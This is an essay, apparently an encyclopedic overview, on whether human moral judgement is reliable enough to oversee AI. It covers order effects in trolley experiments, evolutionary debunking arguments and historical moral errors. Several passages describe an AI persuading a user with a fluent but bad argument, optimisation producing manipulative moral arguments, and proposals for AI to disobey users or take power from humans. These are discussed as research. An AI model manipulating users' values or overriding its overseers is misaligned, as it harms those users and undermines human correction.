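# Human moral unreliability and the corruption of human values by AI

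## What is the worry about human judgement and AI?

Many plans for safe artificial intelligence (AI) leave the final decisions to people, who tell the system what they want, approve or reject what it does, and correct it when it goes wrong. Some philosophers and AI safety researchers doubt that human judgement is a sound basis for safety. They argue that people reason poorly about moral and philosophical questions, and that AI systems could change people's values in ways those people would reject on reflection. The debate draws on moral psychology, metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether any of them are true), and the engineering of systems that learn from human feedback.

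Suppose a teacher sends money to her elderly mother and has begun to resent it. She asks an AI system for the best argument on whether grown children owe their parents anything. It gives a fluent argument that obligations come only from consent and nobody consents to having parents, so she owes hers nothing. She raises a few objections and gets a plausible reply to each. Within a year she has stopped the payments and moved abroad. The argument was bad. If obligations came only from consent, a passer-by would have no duty to pull a drowning child out of a pond. The teacher firmly believes in that duty, but she never noticed that it contradicts the argument. The system had no hidden aim, its developers had built it to be helpful, and she would have given its answer the highest rating.

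### Basic terms

The change was in the teacher's *values*, the lasting principles by which a person judges what matters. A wish to skip one month's payment would have been a passing preference. She believed she was engaging in *reflection*, which means thinking over one's values, alone or with others, in order to improve them. *Value drift* is any change in values over time, whether good or bad. Most people's values at fifty differ from those they had at fifteen, and few of them mind. *Value corruption* is a change in values that came about in a way that gives the person reason to reject it. The definition depends on how the change happened, so it also covers someone who was tricked into a better opinion.

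An AI system has a *human in the loop* when a person's approval or feedback steers it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed this approach for building agents that behave as the user intends. The system first learns a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, by interacting with the user. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, then adjusts the agent until its behaviour scores well. In such a system, the teacher's top marks would count as evidence of good behaviour.

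Two further terms, *distributional shift* and *adversarial example*, come from machine learning. Suppose a program learns to tell cats from dogs using only daytime photographs, then starts making mistakes at night because conditions differ from those in which it learned. That change in conditions is a distributional shift. To find an adversarial example, someone tries out tiny changes to a photograph of a cat, too slight for a person to notice, until one makes the program answer "dog" with great confidence. A search can produce such errors without anyone intending harm. Software that drafts a thousand moral arguments and keeps whichever one readers find most convincing is also searching, and if a few bad arguments are extremely convincing, it will tend to find them.

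### Where the worry comes from

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, did the most to apply this vocabulary to people. The research organisation Forethought interviewed him in *Could AI help solve philosophy*. *AI safety* (2017), a forum post, had already listed three human problems beside one AI issue, and one of its categories was people's poor predictions of how AI systems would behave. In December 2018, Dai went further and treated the person as a system with its own safety problems. He wrote that many AI safety problems "are likely to have counterparts in humans", so designers should not start by assuming that humans are safe. He called these counterparts *human safety problems*. They are failures in the human who directs an AI, rather than in the AI itself.

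Dai's companion post, "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety", distinguishes the corruption of human values that a helpful AI might cause by accident from the corruption that someone else's AI might cause on purpose. The post is listed under 16 December in the archive of GreaterWrong (2018), a mirror of the forum LessWrong.

One of Dai's examples of distributional shift is a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures evolve by accident. The player has to decide whether she may switch it off. The answer might depend on whether she saves the game first, whether she means to resume it, and whether identical creatures are living in other copies of the game. Human feelings about killing developed when no person or animal could be saved and restored, and they give no consistent answer here. Leaving the game running could also be a mistake, because if the creatures don't matter, the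 computer's resources could have done some good elsewhere.

Dai saw an opportunity as well, since AI might assist the safety mechanisms that people already have, such as moral reflection. He also suggested transferring power from "probably unsafe humans" to AI systems that designers had made safe from the ground up, though a reader can agree with him about the problem without accepting that proposal.

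Two months later Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, gave the problem a wider setting. A good long-term future, he argued, depends on right answers to many hard philosophical questions, and he knew of five ways in which AI might not spoil the chance of getting them:

- People solve the questions in advance and build the answers in.
- People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that in.
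- AI learns to do philosophy from humans, or from simulations of them.
- Everyone halts technological progress after AI arrives and before space colonisation, and humanity spends thousands or millions of years on a "long reflection".
- AI systems stay corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from their users, and enough of those users care about getting philosophy right.

*The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* explains that Dai wrote about human safety problems partly in reply to people who placed their hopes in corrigible AI. His writings described how hard it would be to keep the users safe in the meantime. One commenter dismissed the whole list as an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that when people have worked on a problem for some time and every plausible approach looks difficult, this is useful evidence that the problem is hard. The commenter agreed that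 it was at least an indicator.

Dai has since broadened the worry. His November 2025 list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, has a heading for "human-AI safety", which covers catastrophic risks from the interaction between human nature and AI design. These include manipulation and the corrupting effect of power that AI might give people. They also include problems that need not involve any mistake, such as conflicts between different people's values and competition for status.

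### Wrong by what standard?

Calling the teacher's new view a mistake requires a standard for moral error. On one reading, a moral view is mistaken if it conflicts with the moral facts, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them. Philosophers call the belief in such facts moral realism. On the other reading, a person's moral view is mistaken if it conflicts with what she would accept after good reflection, with enough time and information and without pressure. The teacher's view is mistaken in this second sense if thinking about the drowning child would have changed her mind. Whether it is mistaken in the first sense depends on what grown children really owe their parents.

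The worry is most serious if there are moral facts, because a whole society could then agree, reflect for centuries and still be wrong. Evolutionary debunking arguments give one reason to fear this, and Dale and Saad examine what they would mean for AI in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Roughly, the argument is that natural selection favoured certain moral dispositions because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and would have favoured them whether or not they tracked any moral facts. If so, the obviousness of a moral belief is weak evidence that it is true. A moral realist who accepts this has grounds to distrust even calm and careful judgement. Constructivists, who hold that moral truths arise from the attitudes of valuers, have less to fear, because on their view there was no independent truth for evolution to miss.

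If the standard is the person's own reflection, some apparent evidence of error no longer counts. Two people who disagree about euthanasia may both be free of error, since each might reflect carefully and keep her original view. Contradictions within one person's views still count against her. But the danger of corruption gets worse, because AI can influence the very reflection that supplies the standard. If a hundred more conversations with the same system would only confirm the teacher in her view, her later agreement proves little. So this reading needs an account of what makes reflection good. Reflection has sometimes led people to theories that called for killing a whole class of their neighbours, when a gut feeling against killing would have served them better.

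Some people accept neither standard. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of short notes, Dai complains that the field of AI alignment inherited a belief that metaethics is solved. Commenters disagree about metaethics in the replies, which gives his complaint some support. One commenter denies that any correct system of ethics exists. Elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter holds that "you dictate your values, they are whatever you believe they are". If that is right, nobody can be deeply mistaken about their own values. People can still be mistaken about the facts they apply their values to, and they can still object to how someone changed their minds. The remaining worry is smaller and mostly about manipulation.

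In the discussion under *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai writes that if everyone ought to converge on the same values, all of today's conflicts between people are really mistakes. He says he cannot tell whether this is so.

### The argument and what would test it

In numbered form, the argument looks like this:

1. People judge moral questions unreliably.
2. Outside influence can change their values, sometimes in ways that they would reject on reflection.
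3. AI will change people's values more, or faster, than earlier influences did.
4. Human oversight passes the overseer's faults on to the AI system.
5. So obedient AI is not enough for a good outcome.

The conclusion does not need every premise. If people already judge badly and oversight copies their judgement, obedient AI will act on bad judgement even if nobody's values change. If people judge well today but AI later corrupts their values, obedient AI will end up serving the corrupted values. Both cases require oversight to pass the human fault on to AI, so the conclusion depends most on the fourth premise.

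No one can check moral judgements against a set of known correct answers, so evidence that people are unreliable has to be indirect. Experimenters can give the same people the same dilemma in a different order or wording and see whether their verdicts change. Historians can point to practices, such as slavery, that almost everyone in a society once accepted. Evidence for reliability would include verdicts that stay the same under rewording and opponents who come to agree after discussion, although on a realist view people could agree consistently and still be wrong. Dai suspects that people judge sensibly only in a small region of the situations they might face, which is a stronger claim than the premise requires. Everyday dilemmas cannot test this claim, but cases as strange as the evolving game might.

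It is hard to show that people's values can change, because people under pressure often say what is expected of them. The best evidence would be people who adopted new principles, lived by them for years when nobody was watching, and later came to see them as something others had done to them. If most people who seemed to change had only complied outwardly, and returned to their old principles once the pressure stopped, values would look sturdier than the argument assumes. If someone's questionnaire answers change ten minutes after they read an essay, that shows little either way, because the new answers may reflect a passing opinion.

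The claim about AI is a comparison, so a study of AI alone could not establish it. Researchers would have to put the same question to similar groups, have some people discuss it with an AI system while others discussed it with a person or read a pamphlet, and ask again months later. The premise would be weaker if the AI changed people's views no more than the pamphlet did. The premise would matter less if people still held their new view after hearing the best case against it. Scale matters as well as the size of the effect on each person, because a system with millions of users can push them all the same way at once, which human persuaders can rarely do. Speed also matters because defences take time to build. Dai thinks that defending people against AI persuasion may require a solution to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it good, and that this may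 take several decades. He bases this estimate on slow progress in related fields such as metaethics, which is weak evidence for a forecast, and partial defences may be possible without a full solution.

Oversight depends heavily on an assumption, stated by Leike (2019) in slides on reward modelling, that for many tasks people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. For example, someone who cannot cook can tell that a meal tastes bad. Moral argument may be an exception. The teacher had to think of the drowning child to see the flaw in the argument about consent, and finding counterexamples is also much of the skill of producing such arguments. Experimenters could test this by planting flawed moral arguments among sound ones and counting how many overseers catch, with and without help. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) called for experiments on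 how real people interact with alignment methods, and urged researchers to start without waiting for better machine learning.

Oversight could also do harm by being too cautious. A discussion published by Forethought raises the possibility that people could lock in something mediocre by selecting against moral reasoning that looks weird to them. The worry about human judgement would be weaker if different overseers' errors cancelled out, or if systems learned a person's considered views and ignored her slips. Careful overseers might also have the AI guard against corrupting them, as the alignment researcher Rohin Shah suggested in reply to Dai.

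Even if all four premises hold, disobedient AI would not necessarily do better. A system that overruled its users would still need to get its values from somewhere, and its designers are human too. Leike's slides focus on aligning one agent to one user, and list "When should the agent be disobedient?" among the important questions they set aside. But if AI systems come to reason about ethics better than people do, obedience would tie them to the worse judgement. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* starts from a bleak estimate of human competence in philosophy and considers what it would mean for an AI to be aligned to such a species.

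The stakes may also be lower than Dai fears. One commenter on his 2019 post suggested that a pretty good future might require far less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai granted "a significant chance that we could just get lucky", but said he did not want to rely on it. A commenter on *Problems I've tried to legibilize* proposed testing whether, given an AI that is corrigible and aligned in the ordinary sense, anyone can tell a plausible story in which an unsolved problem still leads to catastrophe. The longer a problem goes without such a story, the commenter argued, the less likely it is to cause a catastrophe. That is a fair rule where many people have tried to find such a story, but Shah noted in 2019 that almost no one was working on this problem. Dai has also asked for empirical evidence of how serious it is.

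## How reliable are people, trained philosophers included, when they judge moral questions?

Experiments on how the order and wording of cases affect moral judgments often use the trolley problem. In one version, Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In another, Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Many people accept diverting the boxcar, but most reject pushing the man.

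The order in which people read the two cases affects their verdicts. People condemn the push in either order, but those who read Push first tend to condemn flipping the switch as well, while those who read Switch first are more likely to approve of it. The cases are the same in both orders, so some of these verdicts depend on the reading order, which nobody would offer as a reason.

### The expertise defence

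Philosophers who use such cases as evidence can reply that most members of the public have never thought about trolleys, so their unstable judgments are weak evidence about people who have studied ethics for decades. This reply is called the *expertise defence*. According to Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), it requires that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and be less susceptible to irrelevant factors.

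The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral cases in varying orders to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. Among the non-academics, 53% rated Switch and Push as morally equal when Switch came first, and 68% did so when Push came first. The figures were 54% and 73% for the philosophers, and 50% and 75% for those with a philosophy doctorate and competence in ethics.

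The questionnaire ended with a question about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine is the standard explanation for why flipping the switch might be acceptable and pushing the man might not. Of the philosophers who had read Switch first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. The gap grew when the experimenters also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck (such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl). The doctrine was endorsed by 70% of philosophers when both pairs were ordered to encourage different verdicts on the two cases, compared with 28% when both were ordered to encourage equal verdicts. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, concluded that philosophical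 skill in such cases is largely skill at finding principles to justify verdicts that have the same causes as everyone else's.

A commenter objected that ethical theory should work by fitting principles to judgments about cases. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle found this way might still be true, but he complained that the philosophers' judgments shifted under influences they themselves would reject.

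The finding about principles has not held up well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. This time 59% of the philosophers endorsed double effect after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second, a difference that chance could easily produce. The new questionnaire differed from the old one in several ways, and too few philosophers took it under the original conditions for a proper comparison, but the result is still reason not to rely on the 2012 figures for principles.

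The effect on verdicts did replicate. Respondents read Switch together with either Push or a variant, Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. Among those who read Push, 24% rated the two cases as equal when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. Order was assigned at random, so the verdicts of at least a fifth of these people depended on it. Philosophers' verdicts shifted about as much as everyone else's.

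The 2015 study also tested whether reflection or expertise reduced the effect of order. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering each question. They spent about twice as long on the trolley cases as the other participants, but the order of the cases swayed them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or a stable opinion from before the experiment, were swayed no less. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the cases equally went from 26% to 56% depending on the order. This was a bigger shift than other philosophers showed, though the difference may be due to chance.

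Wording mattered even more. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read how many people would "be saved" and others how many would "die", though the numbers were the same. In scenarios of this kind, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about saving and 79% when it was about dying, compared with 43% and 83% of the other academics.

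Readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 will die" to mean at least 600, which would justify their different choices. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answered that each wording should then have produced the same choices whether a scenario came first or second. Instead, the choices moved towards an even split once people had seen a similar scenario in the opposite wording.

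Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich also found that philosophers were about as subject as non-philosophers to actor-observer bias, in which people's verdicts depend on whether they imagine themselves as the agent or as an onlooker, although the two groups erred in different directions. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011), Schulz, Cokely and Feltz reported that personality still predicted the judgements of people with verifiable expertise in the free will debate. Horvath and Wiegmann suggest in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post for the philosophy news site Daily Nous, that the expertise defence may only have postponed the problem for philosophers who don't run experiments. They add that later work confirmed the order effects.

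However, philosophers do better than most people on short mathematical puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and one study found philosophy graduate students much better than comparison groups, including schoolteachers, at evaluating arguments and evidence, so the training has some effect. Its benefits may also develop over years of argument, which a questionnaire can't measure. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubted that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic papers on trolley problems, would change her verdict with the order of the cases, though they had looked for a level of expertise that protects against order effects and had not found one.

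### Defending a view one never held

If people find reasons after reaching their verdicts, they might also find reasons for verdicts they never reached. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested this in Sweden with a conjuring trick. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated abstract principles, and others rated current issues such as government surveillance of email. The statements on the first page were printed on a slip lightly glued over a set in which some were reversed. When a participant folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to stronger glue there and stayed behind. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to read email now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

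The researchers then asked each participant to read three answers aloud and explain them. They had reversed two of the three. Participants corrected a little under half of the reversed answers, usually by saying that they must have misread the question, and 69% left at least one uncorrected. Three raters, who did not know which answers were genuine, read transcripts of the explanations. For 53% of participants, all three raters agreed that the person had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

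People caught more reversals when their original ratings were stronger, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals where the original rating was a 1 or a 9. People who described their moral convictions as strong did no better than the rest. Politically active participants were better at immediately noticing reversals on current issues.

People gave coherent reasons for positions they had rejected a few minutes earlier, which shows how little a good explanation proves. The result does not show that anyone's values changed. The researchers explained the trick at the end of the session, so no one knows how long the new opinions would have lasted, and a person who sees her own pen mark on a page has some reason to trust it.

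### Do ethicists behave better?

Another commenter on Schwitzgebel's post suggested that the trolley problem is too contrived for anyone to have consistent responses to it. Schwitzgebel partly agreed, and said this was why most of his work on ethics professors was about their conduct. For *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), he and the philosopher Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments across five American states. They asked respondents what they thought was right and what they did.

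| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate regularly eating mammal meat as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Rate giving 10% of income to charity as good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Average share of income given, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Replies to three emails that looked like students' | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

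The figures for meals and donations are self-reported, which can make people look better than they are. Of the professors who claimed to answer every student email, and whose addresses the researchers had confirmed, only 31% answered all three test messages. According to *The Behavior of Ethicists*, an earlier study of academic libraries found that 8.5% of the ethics books that were off the shelf were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books, though the borrowers were not necessarily ethicists. Reviewing the whole series of studies in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2016) reported that ethicists on average behave just like comparable professors in other fields. A repeat of the survey among 417 professors in German-speaking countries had similar results, except that the ethicists were more likely to be vegetarian.

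Ethicists' behaviour is weaker evidence about their judgement than it looks, since a doctor who smokes can still be right that smoking is harmful. The figures on meat even count a little against the idea that philosophers mostly tailor their principles to suit themselves, because ethicists who wanted to justify eating meat would be unlikely to condemn it. If eating meat is wrong, ethicists have recognised this more often than their colleagues but have changed their behaviour only a little. The studies do undermine one reason for trusting experts, the hope that people who think hard about ethics will live more ethically.

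### The missing feedback

Chess players and weather forecasters get quick, frequent feedback that doesn't depend on their own opinions. A player who misjudges a position tends to lose the game. A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts she can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days when she announced a 70% chance. The teacher who decided that she owed her mother nothing gets no such feedback. She can find out that her mother is short of money, but no later event will show whether she was wrong to stop paying.

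She does get some feedback. If she wrongly believed that her mother had ample savings, a phone call could correct her. Her brother might be angry, and she might feel guilty. But anger and guilt also reflect moral judgements, which can be wrong in the same way as the judgement they are supposed to correct. For example, where nearly everyone accepted slavery, people disapproved of abolitionists.

Referees and seminar audiences reward philosophers for positions that survive objections. That could explain why training improves how philosophers evaluate arguments without reducing the influence of order and wording on their judgments. According to a passage quoted in *(Philosophical) Disagreements are not Rational*, Weinberg, Gonnerman, Buckner and Alexander argued in 2010 that philosophical expertise is unlike the expertise of chess players. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with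 feedback may reduce bias where reflection fails, but giving feedback on moral questions would require already knowing the answers. Their other suggestion, changing how choices are presented, is easier to apply. A person can judge the same case in both orders and both wordings, and distrust her verdict if it changes.

### What disagreement proves

Disagreement can show that many experts are wrong without showing which ones. If experts divide evenly among three theories, no two of which can both be true, then at most a third of them are right on that question, and perhaps none are. Each expert then learns that most of her equally qualified colleagues are wrong, and she needs some reason to think that she is right.

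The 2020 PhilPapers survey, conducted by David Bourget and David Chalmers, asked professional philosophers about consequentialism (what matters is how good the results are), deontology (some acts are required or forbidden whatever the results) and virtue ethics (the central question is what a person of good character would do). Each drew very roughly a third of the respondents. It doesn't follow that at most a third are right, because respondents could accept more than one option and the options can be combined. Someone can consistently think that there are strict duties and that a good character consists largely in caring about them. A similar limit would apply to narrower questions, such as whether results are the only thing that matters.

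The survey of professors contains a clearer example. Sixty per cent of ethicists rated regularly eating mammal meat as bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Either most of the ethicists are wrong or about four fifths of the other professors are. But the question did not distinguish factory-farmed animals from humanely raised ones, so the two groups may have pictured different farms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy*, the philosopher Richard Brandt made the general point in the 1950s that a difference of ethical opinion proves little until someone has checked whether the two sides agree on the facts.

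The count also depends on moral questions having right answers, which some antirealists deny. And it covers only survey questions, which tend to be the ones philosophers argue about. Surveys tend to leave out questions with little dispute, such as whether torturing strangers for fun is permissible.

### Evolutionary debunking

Disagreement can't expose an error that everybody shares. Philosophers use evolutionary debunking arguments to try to expose such errors by examining where moral beliefs come from. Dale and Saad illustrate the logic with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief might be true by luck, but you have lost your reason for holding it, because the pill would have produced it even if it were false.

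In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street argued that natural selection has shaped our values, and she saw no reason to think that knowing moral truths helped our ancestors leave descendants. If such truths hold independently of what anyone values, she argued, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched them.

Parents who were convinced that they should put their own children first left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not the conviction was true. Street gave up the assumption that moral truths are independent of us and defended a form of constructivism, rather than concluding that every moral belief is false. Dale and Saad offer etiquette as a comparison. No one thinks evolution could have misled a whole society about its own table manners, because the society's attitudes determine what its manners are.

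Other versions of the argument target only some values. Philosophers have used them against egoism, the desire for retribution and the preference for our own species. Joshua Greene has used one against deontological values, the kind that forbid pushing the man in front of the boxcar. These narrower arguments are easier to accept, since they don't require giving up all our values at once. They also need more evidence, because a proponent has to show that selection explains the targeted value and does not equally explain the others.

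The main reply to the evolutionary debunking argument is that it proves too much. Selection shaped the whole human mind, including the abilities people use for mathematics and philosophy, and it is hard to see how knowing truths about infinite sets helped anyone survive. If an evolutionary origin discredits moral beliefs, it may also discredit mathematical and philosophical ones, along with some of the reasoning in the debunking argument. A debunker can answer that counting accurately helped our ancestors survive, and that abstract mathematics grew out of counting. The moral realist can then say much the same for ethics, that reasoning has extended and corrected what selection supplied. But people seem able to check those corrections only against more moral judgements, whereas they can check beliefs about geography against an atlas. Whether a doubt this wide undermines itself is a separate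 problem.

Dale and Saad think debunking arguments matter for AI even if they are unsound. They imagine an engineer who must choose the values for a powerful system and has strong but misleading evidence that evolution debunks her own values. It seems wrong for her to build them in anyway. Telling the system to follow "the true moral theory" doesn't obviously help, because choosing that instruction is also a value judgement, and the most sweeping version of the argument applies to it too. An AI system might also encounter the argument on its own and change its values in response, so Dale and Saad propose using debunking arguments to test whether a system stays aligned when it encounters revisionary philosophy.

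How serious this is depends on how large the error is. If human values are slightly off, a system aligned with them will miss the best outcome but still do tolerably well. If they are badly off, it could bring about a moral catastrophe, though not obviously a worse one than people would cause by acting on the same values. An argument that casts doubt on only some values leaves designers more ways to respond. They could rely on the remaining values, or use the system only where the doubtful ones make no difference. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach, which lets several moral views influence what the system does, so that a mistake in one need not decide everything.

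### Where judgement holds up

The experiments also show a good deal of steady judgement. In the 2015 study, changing the order moved the average rating of Push by only 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, though it moved Switch by a full point, from slightly good to slightly bad. Schwitzgebel and Rust opened their survey by asking about stealing $1,000 from a house where one is a guest. Of the 573 professors, 96% gave it one of the two worst ratings on a nine-point scale, and only one called it morally neutral.

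A stable moral judgment can still be false, and a debunker can ask where our horror of theft came from. But judgments in these studies are unstable mainly when serious considerations conflict, as when one death would prevent five. Familiarity with such cases doesn't seem to make people's judgments more stable. It would be surprising if people did better with cases that are both hard and new, like Dai's evolving game, though experimenters have hardly begun to test those. An overseer can probably be trusted to object when an AI system steals from its user. But if the system asks whether it may delete a million simulated creatures to free up a computer, her answer could depend on which comparison it showed her first.

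## What do moral errors once shared by almost everyone show?

If the order of two cases makes some overseers too lenient and others too harsh, their errors may roughly cancel out across a large panel. But averaging can't remove an error that all the members share. Slavery and the compulsory sterilisation of people whom American states considered unfit to have children both rested on errors that almost everyone with power shared. False factual beliefs, self-interest and bad moral principles all contributed, in different proportions.

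### Slavery

Very few people thought slavery wrong three hundred years ago, according to the philosopher Anderson (2014) in *Interview by Simon Cushing*. The early critics she names were Quakers, evangelicals and Enlightenment figures. But enslaved people showed their opposition by walking off plantations without a pass, breaking tools, and killing and roasting their owners' pigs, as she recounts in the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018). So "almost everyone" here means almost everyone whose opinion shaped the law.

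Educated Americans wrote volumes arguing that slaves lived better than Northern wage workers, because an owner would not cast them out when the price of cotton fell. Others claimed that Africans were not rational enough to have natural rights. But according to Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, much of the opposition to emancipation was not openly racist. These opponents predicted that freed slaves would attack their former masters and that the economy would collapse. In Britain, these fears may have mattered as much as racism. People had long tolerated slavery as an evil that was part of life, but when some Protestants attacked it more forcefully, others responded by defending it "ever more idealistically" (Ryrie, 2015, *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*).

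The claim that slaves were contented was false, and the evidence against it was easy to find. Slaves kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not move south to become slaves. Self-interest helps explain why slaveholders missed this, though Anderson thinks many of them sincerely believed they were doing right. Correcting the facts would not have been enough, because the argument also relies on the principle that one person may own another if he treats him well, which a reader could reject without disputing anything about how slaves lived.

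The French philosopher Condorcet was an abolitionist, but he was still wrong about how slavery should end. He accepted that it violated people's rights, but he feared that ending it at once would wreck the economy and ruin slaveholders, so he proposed a gradual scheme that would have kept most of those born into slavery in his day enslaved for decades. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights at once, because their rights were being violated. Anderson sees racial bias in the difference. Condorcet might have replied that freeing slaves was more expensive than letting women vote, but he would have been counting the owners' losses while giving little weight to decades of forced labour.

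British abolitionists changed opinion partly by showing people what slavery was like. They sent artists onto slave ships under false pretences to draw the conditions on board, and organised speaking tours in which freed Africans disproved the claim that Africans could not reason. They also gave clergymen sermons to deliver, petitioned Parliament, boycotted sugar, and told their members how each legislator had voted. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown says opponents of the slave trade focused on confronting people with things they already knew but preferred to ignore. If he is right, ignorance was only part of the factual problem, because people can know a fact and still arrange their lives so that they seldom have to consider it.

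### Eugenic sterilisation

Eugenics aimed to improve a population's heredity by controlling who had children. Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907, and in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the United States Supreme Court upheld Virginia's by eight votes to one. Virginia had placed Carrie Buck, a young woman from a poor family, in an institution for people it called epileptic or feeble-minded. Officials claimed that Buck, her mother and her baby daughter were all feeble-minded. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a nation that could ask its best citizens to die for it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who drained its strength. He compared the operation to compulsory vaccination and concluded, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." By the usual estimates, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws, most of them after the ruling.

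Respected scientists and reformers supported the policy. Harry Laughlin, of the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, wrote a model law for the states and gave evidence about Buck without meeting her. The biologist David Starr Jordan, Stanford's first president, and the economist Irving Fisher were prominent eugenicists. The birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger favoured sterilising people she considered unfit. Many supporters thought they were using science to prevent poverty and suffering. The Catholic Church was the most important organised opponent, and some geneticists criticised the science.

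Factual errors played a larger part in this case. Eugenicists treated feeble-mindedness as a single inherited defect and counted poverty and pregnancy outside marriage as signs of it. Buck said a relative of her foster parents had raped her, and her daughter later made the honour roll at school. Self-interest played a smaller part than in slavery. States hoped to save money by sterilising inmates and releasing them, and institutions wanted legal protection for their doctors, but most of the movement's academic supporters had little to gain personally. These supporters were also better educated than most of their critics.

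Better genetics would have removed much of the practical case for sterilisation, but it would not have refuted the moral principle behind it. Even if the officials had been right about all three generations of Buck's family, Holmes's argument would still have depended on the premise that a state may operate on people against their will to spare itself the cost of their children. His comparison with vaccination obscures how much that premise permits, because a vaccination also protects the patient and does not take away anyone's chance of having a family.

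### How likely are we to be making such an error?

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our society is probably committing some great wrong without knowing it. He calls wrongdoing catastrophic if it is serious (closer to death or slavery than to insult), affects many people, and involves many members of society.

His first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society approved of something terrible, such as slavery, torture or wars of conquest, and many of the people responsible sincerely believed they were good. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. We can see that our values have improved since then, but not how much they still need to improve. Some generation may eventually get everything right, but its parents would probably have got nearly everything right. Williams's parents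 grew up when people took racial segregation for granted, so his generation is probably not the one.

Williams admits that his picture of the past is largely his own impression, and he writes for readers who believe in moral facts. But someone who measures error by what people would accept on reflection can make a similar argument. If many slaveholders would have condemned slavery after enough calm and informed thought, we may be doing things that we would condemn after similar thought.

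The other argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. We might be mistaken about whether animals or fetuses matter morally, how harshly to punish criminals, or how much we owe to the world's poor, and an error on any of these could wrong a million or more victims a year. Caution does not always help, because in many cases the opposite mistake is also possible. For example, a country that is too reluctant to fight wars may leave people under tyranny.

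Even someone who is confident about each question should then be much less confident that she is right about all of them. Suppose she faces ten independent questions and has a 95% chance of getting each one right. Her chance of making no errors is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With fifteen questions, the number Williams uses, the chance is about 46%.

Real moral errors are seldom independent. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a single bias affects all ten of her judgements. If she has the bias, she gets each question right only half the time, and otherwise she gets them all right. Her chance of error on any one question is still 5%, but her chance of making no errors rises to about 90%. If she does err, she will typically be wrong about five questions. Errors that exclude each other have the reverse effect. For example, nobody can punish a crime both too harshly and too leniently. If no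 two of the ten errors could occur together, her chance of avoiding them all would fall to 50%.

| How the ten possible errors are related | Chance of no error | Average number of errors, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| No two can occur together | 50% | 1 |
| Independent | 60% | 1.2 |
| Linked by the shared bias described above | 90% | 5 |
| All occur together or not at all | 95% | 10 |

The expected number of errors is one half in every row. Shared causes make a clean record more likely, but they also make the failures worse. Racism was one such cause, since it supported slavery, colonial conquest and segregation.

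Williams chose the 5% figure as an illustration, and no one has measured it. He thinks it is too low for some questions and that a full list would have far more than fifteen. A critic could answer that the chance of being *catastrophically* wrong is much smaller for many of them. If it were 1% for each of fifteen independent questions, there would be an 86% chance of no catastrophic error. The argument makes it unreasonable to be certain that our society has no great blind spot, but it can't settle whether one is more likely than not.

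### Protest and argument

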